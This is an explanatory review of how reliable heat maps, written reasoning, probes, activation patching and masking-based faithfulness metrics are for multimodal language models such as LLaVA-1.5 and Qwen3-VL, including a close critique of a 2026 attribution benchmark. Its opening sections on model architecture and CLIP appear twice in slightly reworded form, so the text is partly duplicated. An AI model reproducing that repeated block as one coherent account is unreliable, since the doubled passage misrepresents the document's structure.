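# The reliability of explanation and mechanistic interpretability tools for multimodal large language models

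## The models, the tools and what reliability means

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text, and sometimes sound or video, and replies in text. A user can upload a street photograph and ask what colour the bus is, or upload a chest X-ray and ask whether it shows pneumonia. The user cannot tell from the reply alone how much of it came from the image and how much from the wording of the question. Several kinds of tools are meant to show this: heat maps over the image, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and methods that read or edit the numbers inside the network. These last methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers do not yet know how reliable any of these tools are, and much of the evidence comes from small open models, text-only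 models, and CLIP, an image–text model that cannot generate text.

### From a photograph to an answer

Many interpretability studies use LLaVA-1.5, an open MLLM from 2023. Suppose a user gives it a photograph and the question "What colour is the bus?" The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder then computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each patch. The encoder's layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain information about the bus below it. A high score for a patch on a heat map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pixels in that patch mattered.

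The connector then converts each patch vector into a visual token, a vector in the same format as the language model's word vectors. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, reports that the model's connector, a small two-layer network, worked better than the single linear step in the original LLaVA. A lookup table gives each word or word fragment in the question a vector of the same length. The language model receives both kinds of vector in a single sequence and, after a few dozen layers, assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. For example, it might assign 0.85 to "red", 0.06 to "orange" and tiny amounts to everything else. The software picks an entry, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one. Many explanation tools try to identify what raised one of these probabilities, such as the one for "red".

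Newer models keep this outline but change how the parts connect. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, the connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a second route, adapted from an earlier design called DeepStack. Extra connectors take vectors from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and add them to the first three layers of the language model, so the image enters at four places instead of one.

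A tool that scores only the input tokens can miss image information that enters the model at deeper layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, fed the input and the deeper layers two versions of the same photograph, with one object red in one version and blue in the other, and recorded which version the answer followed. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the deeper layers received the recoloured version, and 5% changed when only the input did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object only at the input changed 65 to 74% of answers, while recolouring it only at the deeper layers changed none. At least for questions about colour, an input-only heat map would therefore miss the route that determines most answers in the original DeepStack model but catch it in Qwen3-VL, and a user couldn't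 tell from the map which case applied.

*Where to Connect?* (2026) distinguishes models with a connector like LLaVA's from models such as Flamingo, whose language model draws on the image through separate cross-attention layers. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) describes "native" multimodal models that drop the connector and train the vision and language parts together. Interpretability research has covered these designs unevenly. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) left out models that both interpret and generate images because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them.

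### Why results on CLIP may not carry over

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each outputs a single vector, and the similarity of the two vectors is the score for how well an image and a caption match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Training raises the score of true pairs and lowers the score of mismatched ones, so CLIP can rank captions, but it can't answer a question in words. Researchers often test explanation tools on CLIP first because it takes little compute to run, its components are easy to study, and LLaVA-1.5 and other MLLMs use its image encoder. However, findings about the encoder may not hold for the larger model around it.

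In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen. They tested both models on pairs of pictures that differ only in whether one object is to the left or the right of another. CLIP picked the right caption 49.0% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while LLaVA-1.5 did so 96.6% of the time. When a model had to match both pictures in a pair correctly, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2%.

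The encoder holds the information, but CLIP's score doesn't use it. Much of the difference arises because CLIP uses one summary vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA-1.5 uses all 576 patch vectors. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector as its visual input, its left/right accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 84.5% for a similar retrained version. Training CLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's data did not help. A heat map for CLIP's score explains what happened to the summary vector, which the MLLM doesn't use.

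The opposite mismatch also occurs, in that an MLLM can fail to use information its encoder registers. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the picture that the question was about and studied 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed. In those cases, a simple classifier applied to the encoder of each of six MLLMs could tell blurred from clean pictures 72 to 79% of the time, yet the models' top answer token changed in only 2 to 11% of cases. Qwen3-VL's 2% was close to guaranteed, because Zhang selected cases in which its output hardly changed. The other five models were not used in the selection, and their top token changed in just 6 to 11% of cases. I would be more careful than Zhang about what the classifier proves, because blur has its own texture, and detecting that texture is easier than retaining the detail that the question asks for.

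## The models, the tools and what reliability means

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text, and replies in text. A user can upload a street photograph and ask what colour the bus is, or upload a chest X-ray and ask whether it shows pneumonia. The user cannot tell from the reply alone how much of it came from the image and how much from the wording of the question. Several kinds of tools are meant to show this: heat maps over the image, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and methods that read or edit the numbers inside the network. The last group belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. How reliable these explanations are is an open research question, and much of the evidence comes from small open models, text-only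 models, and CLIP, an image–text model that cannot generate text.

### From a photograph to an answer

Many interpretability studies use LLaVA-1.5, an open MLLM from 2023. Suppose a user gives it a photograph and asks, "What colour is the bus?" The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder then computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each patch. The encoder's layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain information about the bus beneath it. A high score for a patch on a heat map therefore does not necessarily mean that the pixels in that patch mattered.

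The connector then converts each patch vector into the format of the language model's word vectors, producing a visual token. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, reports that the model's connector, a small two-layer network, worked better than the single linear step in the original LLaVA. A lookup table gives each word or word fragment in the question a vector of the same length as the visual tokens. The language model receives both kinds of vector in a single sequence and, after a few dozen layers, assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. For example, it might assign 0.85 to "red", 0.06 to "orange" and tiny amounts to everything else. The software picks an entry, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one. Many explanation tools try to identify what raised one of these probabilities, such as the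 one for "red".

Newer models keep this outline but change how the image reaches the language model. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, the connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a second route, adapted from an earlier design called DeepStack. Extra connectors take vectors from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and add them to the first three layers of the language model, so the image enters at four places instead of one.

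Some vision-language models receive image information at deeper layers as well as at the input, which matters for any tool that scores only the input tokens. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the input and the deeper layers different versions of the same photograph, with one object red in one version and blue in the other, and recorded which version the answer followed. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the deeper layers received the recoloured version, and 5% changed when only the input received it. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object only at the input changed 65 to 74% of answers, and recolouring it only at the deeper layers changed none. At least for questions about colour, an input-only heat map would therefore miss the deciding route in the original DeepStack model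 and capture it in Qwen3-VL, and a user could not tell from the map which case applied.

*Where to Connect?* (2026) distinguishes models with a connector like LLaVA's from models such as Flamingo, in which the language model draws on the image through separate cross-attention layers. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) describes "native" multimodal models, which drop the connector and train the vision and language parts together. Interpretability research covers these designs unevenly. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), Lin, Basu and colleagues left out models that both interpret and generate images because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them.

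### Why results on CLIP may not carry over

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each outputs a single vector, and the similarity of the two vectors is the score for how well the image and caption match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports training CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, which raises the score of true pairs and lowers the score of mismatched ones. CLIP can therefore rank captions, but it cannot answer a question in words. It takes little compute to run, and its image encoder is part of LLaVA-1.5 and other MLLMs, but findings about CLIP may not hold for those larger models.

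*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder with the same frozen weights. The test used pairs of pictures that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP picked the right caption 49.0% of the time, about what guessing would give, while LLaVA-1.5 picked it 96.6% of the time. When both pictures in a pair had to be matched correctly, the figures were 1.9% and 93.2%.

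So the encoder holds the information, but CLIP's score does not use it. Much of the difference comes from which of the encoder's outputs each system uses. CLIP uses one summary vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA-1.5 uses all 576 patch vectors. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector as its visual input, left/right accuracy was 44.2%, against 84.5% for a version they retrained with the patches. Training CLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's data did not help. A heat map for CLIP's score explains what went into the summary vector, which LLaVA-1.5 does not receive.

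Conversely, an MLLM's answer can stay the same when its encoder registers a change. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the picture that the question was about and studied 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed. On those cases, a simple classifier applied to the encoders of six MLLMs in turn could tell blurred from clean pictures 72 to 79% of the time. The top answer token changed in only 2% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 6 to 11% for the other five models. Qwen3-VL's figure was close to guaranteed, because Zhang selected the cases by how little its output changed, but the other models' outputs were not used in the selection. The classifier result is weaker evidence than it appears, because blur leaves a texture of its own, and detecting that texture is easier than retaining the detail that the question asks for.

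Two further studies suggest that the language model largely determines how well an MLLM uses visual features. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that MLLMs compare visual details much better when the things in the picture have names, and fail on unnameable shapes even when their internal representations still contain the information the task requires. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual features in three MLLMs with CLIP encoders and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. Because the language model can fail to use good features and can compensate for poor ones, a finding about CLIP may not hold for an MLLM built on it.

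### The families of tools

An attribution map scores each patch or word by its contribution to the output and is usually shown as a heat map. Some methods mask parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part, or display the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. Attention is the most contested of these. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) objects that attention shows where signals travel but not whether they affected the output, since removing a region that receives high attention can leave the answer unchanged.

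Users can get written self-explanations even from commercial models whose internals are secret, which probably accounts for much of the method's appeal. They read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, or ask for reasons afterwards. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that convince people over those that describe what the model did.

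Tools that read internal states work on activations, the numbers that a model computes at some layer for a given input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the picture, such as whether it contains a dog, from the activations alone. Zhang's blur detector was a probe. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into vocabulary probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Both tools show what information is present, but not whether the model goes on to use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this limit among the open problems of probing.

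Interventions change the activations. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another, for instance from the red-bus picture into the blue-bus run, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Repeating this across many components can isolate a circuit, a subset of the model that carries out a particular behaviour. Early in 2025, Lin and colleagues called extracting circuits from multimodal models an open problem. *Counting Circuits* (2026) has since studied the problem for visual reasoning in LLaVA-1.5 and two generations of Qwen models.

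Researchers use learned dictionaries because single neurons in a neural network tend to react to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. People or other models then label these items, called features, by looking at inputs that trigger them. Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. A dictionary can divide the network badly and a label can misdescribe a feature, so even a label that reads well needs to be tested.

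### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. A survey in which doctors approve of a heat map therefore measures plausibility. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, and a critic can always find some input on which it goes wrong. It is more useful to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

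The more stable an explanation is, the less it changes when the input changes slightly and the model's behaviour stays the same. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists three existing measures of stability, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the model's internal representations, or in its raw output scores. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of images.

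An invented example shows how faithfulness, plausibility and stability differ. A model is shown a photograph of a kitchen with a banana in the bottom left corner and asked what colour the banana is. It answers "yellow", but suppose it relied only on the word "banana" and would have given the same answer for a blank picture. One tool highlights the middle of the picture for every model. Its maps are stable but not faithful, and because the banana is in the corner, they are not plausible either. A second tool highlights the banana, but faint noise in the picture moves the highlight from the stem to the tip. Its maps are plausible but neither stable nor faithful. A third tool attributes the answer entirely to the word "banana". This is faithful, but a user who expected to see the fruit highlighted would probably find it implausible. Now suppose the noise makes the model read the colour from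 the picture instead, and the answer is still "yellow". To remain faithful, the third tool must shift its attribution from the word to the image patches, which makes it unstable.

The first tool would at least fail an easy check, in which researchers scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, the explanation isn't about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this check from 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues.

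Models do sometimes answer from only part of their input. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a text-only model on multiple-choice reading comprehension and found that 64.0% of its answers stayed the same when they deleted the questions. A faithful explanation of those answers would seem absurd to most readers. Agarwal gives a hypothetical multimodal example in which a system diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes. One map highlights cloudy areas of the lung, another highlights the word "cough", and both look right. The maps would be consistent with a system that combined the two sources, but also with one that ignored the X-ray.

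### When an explanation changes

The last part of the banana example raises a problem for nearly every study that perturbs an input. If the explanation changes but the answer does not, either the tool failed or the model reached the same answer by a different computation. In stability tests, the change usually counts as a failure of the tool. This relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that on similar inputs a model gives similar outputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.

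Ju and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the assumption that an unchanged verdict means unchanged reasoning. To observe a model's reasons without an explanation tool, they built a two-stage model that first selects about 20% of the words in a film review, then judges the review as positive or negative from those words alone. They then searched for near-synonymous rewrites that kept the verdict but changed the selection. With 10% of the words altered, 31.8% of reviews had a rewrite for which the model selected none of the words it had originally selected or their synonyms. This rose to 50.5% with 20% altered. These figures come from a deliberate search on a small text model, and a fifth of a one-sentence review is only a few words, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary noise has this effect. They do show that an unchanged verdict is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, especially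 when only two verdicts are possible.

Du and colleagues found something similar inside an MLLM. They gave the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL-32B a picture with conflicting stripes and kept the normal picture at the input. The conflict switched 20% of answers. After they mildly blurred the input picture, the same conflict switched 81%. Without the conflict, the model answered every question correctly with or without blur, so accuracy did not reveal that the blur had shifted the balance between two routes through the model. The set-up is artificial, since real blur would reach both routes, but a heat map that did not change when the input was blurred would have passed a stability test without showing this shift.

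To reduce the ambiguity, Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions and testing on models hardened against adversarial inputs. An MLLM also outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so a study can require the whole distribution to stay the same, which is a stricter test than comparing two-way classifications. Even then, the model could reach the same distribution in two different ways. Settling the matter requires evidence from inside the model, or from a model whose reasoning the experimenters fixed in advance.

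### Who supplies the explanation

The harm an unreliable explanation tool can do depends on whether the people giving and receiving the explanation share the same interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. The setting is cooperative when a developer debugs her own model, or when a company builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. Everyone wants the most informative explanation, and a misleading heat map wastes time until someone checks it by another method. The setting is adversarial when a bank must explain why it refused a loan, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision and the bank wants one that nobody can challenge. Many different explanations fit the same decision, so the bank can choose a convenient one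 without falsifying anything, and the applicant cannot inspect the model to check it.

Their technical argument concerns tables of personal data and explanations of single decisions, so it applies to MLLMs only by analogy, but their point about incentives applies directly wherever someone gains from a misleading explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that for sufficiently complex models, many explanations of single decisions contain nothing the recipient can act on, even when a developer produces them in good faith for her own use.

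### How researchers test the tools

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they test explanations indirectly. The most direct of these tests is to mask the patches or words that an explanation map ranks highest and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. This assumes that the model processes a masked image much as it processes an intact one. Other researchers edit or construct images so that they know beforehand which region should decide the answer, then compare the map with that region. Stability studies alter the image while the answer stays the same and check whether the explanation changes. If it does, the tool may have failed, or the model may have reached the same answer by a different computation. For written reasoning, researchers can plant a hint or alter the image and check whether the text mentions what influenced the answer.

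Researchers who study internal states copy, delete or rewrite activations, which gives causal evidence about the components they change but little about the rest. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders also have to check whether a second training run would produce the same dictionary, and whether the labels accurately describe the features. A mathematical proof can cover every tool of a given kind, but only for models and inputs that satisfy its premises.

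## Tests that mask parts of the image and the question

Masking the patches that a map ranks highest tests the map fairly only if the question does not give away the answer and the model treats a masked patch as missing information rather than as new image content. Both conditions often fail in MLLMs.

### How each method computes its map

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) compares eight attribution methods on three small open MLLMs. All eight score both the words of the question and the image patches, and explain one output token at a time, such as "red" or "Yes", but they differ in what they measure.

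Input × gradient is the simplest method. It multiplies each input number by its gradient (how fast the score for "red" changes with that number) and adds up the products over a patch. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, each product is exactly what that input contributed. Neural networks are not linear, so the method can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. For example, a toy model might have a single input x, the amount of red in the picture, and a score that equals 2x until the score reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 1, a small change in x doesn't change the score, so the gradient and the attribution are both 0, even though the red produced the entire score.

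Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty baseline, such as a black picture, to the real picture. With picture x, baseline x′ and score f, the attribution for input number i is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the picture. In the toy model, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1 and the red gets full credit. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. Software approximates the integral by sampling points on the path. Ky and colleagues used five steps. In the toy model, five evenly spaced points ending at the picture would give 0.8 instead of 1. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, used 50 steps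 in a comparison of methods on image classifiers.

Grad-CAM works at a layer inside the network, where each patch position holds a long vector. It weights each vector entry by that entry's gradient, averaged over all positions. At each position it then sums the weighted entries and discards negative results. The map is bright where the entries that raise the score for "red" are active. LLaVA-CAM adds smoothing over many noisy samples. Ky and colleagues ran both at layer 7 and built their Grad-CAM by removing the smoothing from LLaVA-CAM, so the two methods are nearly the same in their ranking.

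Attention rollout follows attention weights from layer to layer. Suppose the position that produces the answer gives patch A a weight of 0.6 in the last layer, and patch A gave patch B a weight of 0.5 one layer earlier. Patch B then receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 along this path. Rollout adds up all such paths by multiplying the attention tables of successive layers, with an extra term for the information each position carries forward unchanged. Because rollout uses only attention, the map would be the same for "red" as for "blue". Some tokens, called attention sinks, also collect a lot of attention whatever they contain. A variant called Grad×Rollout makes the map specific to one answer by weighting the attention by its gradient.

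AttnLRP passes the answer's score backwards through the network, splitting it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit's value of 10 is the sum of 6 from one input and 4 from another, and the unit's share of the score is 5, the inputs get 3 and 2. Attention multiplies weights by vectors instead of just adding inputs, so AttnLRP uses a different rule there, dividing the share equally between the weights and the vectors. AttnLRP's developers recommend a further rule for image encoders, but Ky and colleagues left it out because it caused numerical errors. AttnLRP's image maps may therefore have been worse in this comparison than they would be in a full implementation.

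*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Token Activation Map (TAM), which is designed for models that write several words in a row. After its final layer, a language model scores each vocabulary entry by multiplying the current vector by a weight vector for that entry. To make a map for "fork", TAM multiplies the vectors at the image positions by the weight vector for "fork" and keeps the positive scores. These raw maps also highlight areas related to earlier words. In one caption, the map for "fork" included areas belonging to "plate", which the model had already written. TAM therefore averages the earlier words' maps, giving more weight to words more relevant to "fork". It scales this average to fit the "fork" map as closely as possible and subtracts it from that map. A filter then removes isolated bright spots.

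Li, Wang and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but TAM never changes the input or the model, so it cannot show by itself that a patch had an effect. TAM is also limited in models such as LLaVA-1.5, which place the image before the question and let each position use information only from earlier positions. The vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks. For a given photograph, TAM's raw map for "Yes" would be the same whether the question was "Is there a dog?" or "Is there a bus?", and only the subtraction could make the result depend on the question.

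### Deletion and insertion

To test a map by deletion, a researcher masks the highest-ranked 10% of patches and records the probability of the original answer, then masks the top 20%, and so on until no patches are left. Insertion runs the other way, from a fully masked picture to a complete one, revealing the highest-ranked patches first. Let f(I, T) be the probability of the answer given image I and question T, and let Iₖ be the top fraction k of the patches. Then:

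deletion = ∫₀¹ f(I without Iₖ, T) dk

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(Iₖ with the rest masked, T) dk

Each score is the average probability over the whole run. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, and researchers often report insertion minus deletion. If one map lowers the probability of "red" from 0.90 to 0.30 over the first 10% of patches, and the probability then stays at 0.30, its deletion score is about 0.33. A map that lowers the probability evenly from 0.90 to 0.30 over the whole run scores 0.60. The test for words works the same way, with the image left intact.

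Li, Wang and colleagues decided against this kind of test for TAM because masking the input can change the text the model writes, and the word they wanted to explain may no longer appear. Instead, they measured how well the maps overlapped with the outlines of objects, which they acknowledge is a test of plausibility. Ky and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the original answer fixed and measuring its probability given the masked input, regardless of what the model would then have written.

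Researchers can also use masking to compare a map with a simple rule of thumb. Agarwal cites a 2024 experiment by Neo and colleagues, who removed visual tokens from several vision-language models and measured how well the models could still identify an object. Removing the tokens at the object's location generally impaired identification more than removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest, so in that setting the object's location was a better guide than the gradient map to which tokens the models needed.

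### When the question gives the answer away

Ky and colleagues consider an extreme case of cross-modal redundancy, in which the model is certain of its answer from either the image or the question alone. Masking or revealing patches doesn't change that certainty, so every map, even one that ranks the patches at random, gets a deletion score of 1.0, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1.0, the best possible.

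They illustrate the problem with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and treat a human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation. Masking the box hardly lowered the model's confidence. However, the box shows where the racket is, not what the model used. If the model said yes because of the wording, the flat curve is correct and the box is an unfaithful explanation. The test fails in a narrower case, where the model uses the racket but can still answer from the wording when the racket is masked.

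A language prior, meaning what a model can guess from the question alone, can be hard to see in an accuracy figure. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were MLLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that used only the image. The better of the text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3%, ahead of two of the five MLLMs. It declined to answer some questions, and counting those as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%, still ahead of those two MLLMs.

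The text-only model's prior was mostly a tendency to answer yes, which raises scores on tests where yes is usually right, so its results don't show that it had learned much medicine. It answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, while a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%, which is worse than always answering no.

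On the 1,976 questions that required the image, Lotfinia and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, on which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The text-only model MedGemma-27B-text scored 53.0%. Three of the five MLLMs did better, with MedGemma-1.5-4B at 57.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B at 61.0% and Gemma-4-26B at 63.4%. According to a summary of the paper's June 2026 version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, text-only models reach accuracy comparable to that of multimodal ones. The current figures support that only for the weaker MLLMs, since Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 14.1 points on the questions both answered.

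Every answer from LLaVA-Med-7B, one of the two medical MLLMs in the study, was yes, regardless of the image. Masking parts of the X-ray never changed an answer, so a test based on its answers would correctly rate all maps as equally useless. The maps could still look convincing. For example, TAM rescales every map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which produces a bright spot even if the scores barely differ between patches.

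### Scoring image and words together

Agarwal argued in 2025 that tests of multimodal explanations should measure what the image and the text contribute in combination, and called this requirement "synergistic faithfulness". Ky and colleagues turned the idea into a metric with the same name. It is built on an interaction term:

v(both) − v(image only) − v(words only) + v(neither)

Here v is the probability the model gives the answer when only the named inputs are visible. The following values are invented for a yes-or-no question, where a model with no information might give each answer a probability of 0.50.

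| Case | Both | Image only | Words only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough (redundancy) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| The model needs both (synergy) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| The model uses only the words | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the redundant case, the image and the words each add 0.35 alone but only 0.40 together, 0.30 less than the sum of the two. In the synergistic case, neither adds anything alone, but together they add 0.40.

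Synergistic Faithfulness applies this term to the patches and words that an attribution method ranks highest. Let Tₖ be the top fraction k of the words, and let ∅ stand for a fully masked image or question. At each k, the metric calculates the interaction once by masking the top features while everything else stays visible, and once by revealing them while everything else stays masked:

deletion term = f(I without Iₖ, T without Tₖ) − f(I without Iₖ, T) − f(I, T without Tₖ) + f(I, T)

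insertion term = f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, ∅) − f(∅, Tₖ) + f(∅, ∅)

The final score is the average of the two terms over all values of k. Ky and colleagues say a method scores high if and only if it finds features that work together across image and text.

That is a narrower property than faithfulness. If a model uses only the words, changing the image never changes f, and the formula reduces to f(T without Tₖ) − f(T) − f(T without Tₖ) + f(T) = 0. The insertion term cancels in the same way. Every method therefore scores zero on such a model, whether it identifies the decisive word or ranks the words at random. The ordinary deletion test for words would distinguish between these two methods.

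Redundancy causes a worse problem. Suppose a method correctly identifies both the patch and the word, each of which is enough to give the answer. With the values in the table, it scores about −0.30 at nearly every step. A method that ranks both last scores about 0 until the final step, because masking irrelevant features changes nothing. The metric therefore ranks the method that found both cues below the one that missed them, although Ky and colleagues designed it to stop redundancy from penalising faithful methods.

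### What the benchmark found

Ky and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model. The main text gives the third model as InternVL-3.5-2B, but the appendix lists an InternVL2-2B checkpoint. They could not include proprietary models because their interfaces don't give access to the necessary numbers. The questions came from three datasets designed to limit guessing from the text: RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present; CVBench, which includes counting questions; and MMStar, a multiple-choice test.

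They first ranked the eight methods and a random baseline by insertion minus deletion, once for patches and once for words. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The rankings agreed on the order of 17 of the 36 possible pairs and disagreed on the other 19. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, which was built to require the image, but neither was statistically significant.

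Ky and colleagues conclude that the tests themselves fail when image and text are redundant. The higher figure for MMStar fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that a method can rank words well and patches badly. AttnLRP is a likely example because it was missing a rule for image encoders. On LLaVA-1.5, it scored between 0.32 and 0.37 for words on the three datasets but only 0.01 to 0.02 for patches, where random order scored close to zero. If methods do differ in this way, the two rankings need not match.

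Two sets of results in the appendix also suggest technical faults. For Qwen2.5-VL, all nine entries scored between −0.005 and 0.008 for patches on all three datasets, so the order of masking made almost no difference on average. Redundancy could explain that, but so could a mismatch between the patches that the methods ranked and the patches that the software masked. Random order also scored −0.633 for words on LLaVA-1.5 with RePOPE. It should average about zero, because the words it reveals at each step are as random a selection as the words it leaves behind in deletion. RePOPE's questions look alike, so the software could have produced this score by reusing the same "random" order. Either fault would distort the rankings behind the −0.06.

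The results for Synergistic Faithfulness are below. The gain over random is estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between MLLMs, datasets and individual questions.

| Method | Mean score (standard deviation) | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 (0.13) | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.101 (0.14) | 0.028 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.099 (0.13) | 0.026 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.017 |
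| Integrated gradients | 0.089 (0.12) | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 (0.11) | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 (0.11) | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 (0.11) | 0.008 |
| Random order | 0.073 (0.10) | – |

The three methods based on attention performed best, and the two designed for MLLMs barely beat random order. With thousands of questions, even the small differences from random are statistically significant. But AttnLRP's lead over random is only about a quarter of the standard deviation, so the average is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular question. The best method also depends on the benchmark, since Grad×Rollout beat AttnLRP on CVBench and MMStar.

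The scores are so close partly because every run ends with everything masked or revealed, when the order no longer matters and all methods get the same interaction term. Random order therefore gets a positive score wherever image and text work together at all. The scores also depend heavily on the MLLM. On RePOPE, random order scored 0.126 on the InternVL model, while the best method on Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.079 and the best on LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.036. A developer therefore could not use the metric to compare how faithful explanations are across models.

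Ky and colleagues suspect that TAM and LLaVA-CAM work too much like object detectors. In one of their examples, the question asked for the number of scarves in the picture, and both methods highlighted a bright red mat on the ground. The example is suggestive, but it was judged by eye, and the model may in fact have been using the mat.

### How far the Shapley comparison supports the metric

As evidence that their metric is accurate, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory. The index averages the interaction between one patch and one word over every possible selection of the other patches and words. With about 2,000 patches and words, there are roughly 2 to the power of 2,000 selections, too many to calculate the index directly. Ky and colleagues therefore divided the patches and words into eight groups: the method's top patches, its top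 words, and six mixed groups of the rest. Eight groups have only 256 combinations, few enough to run them all.

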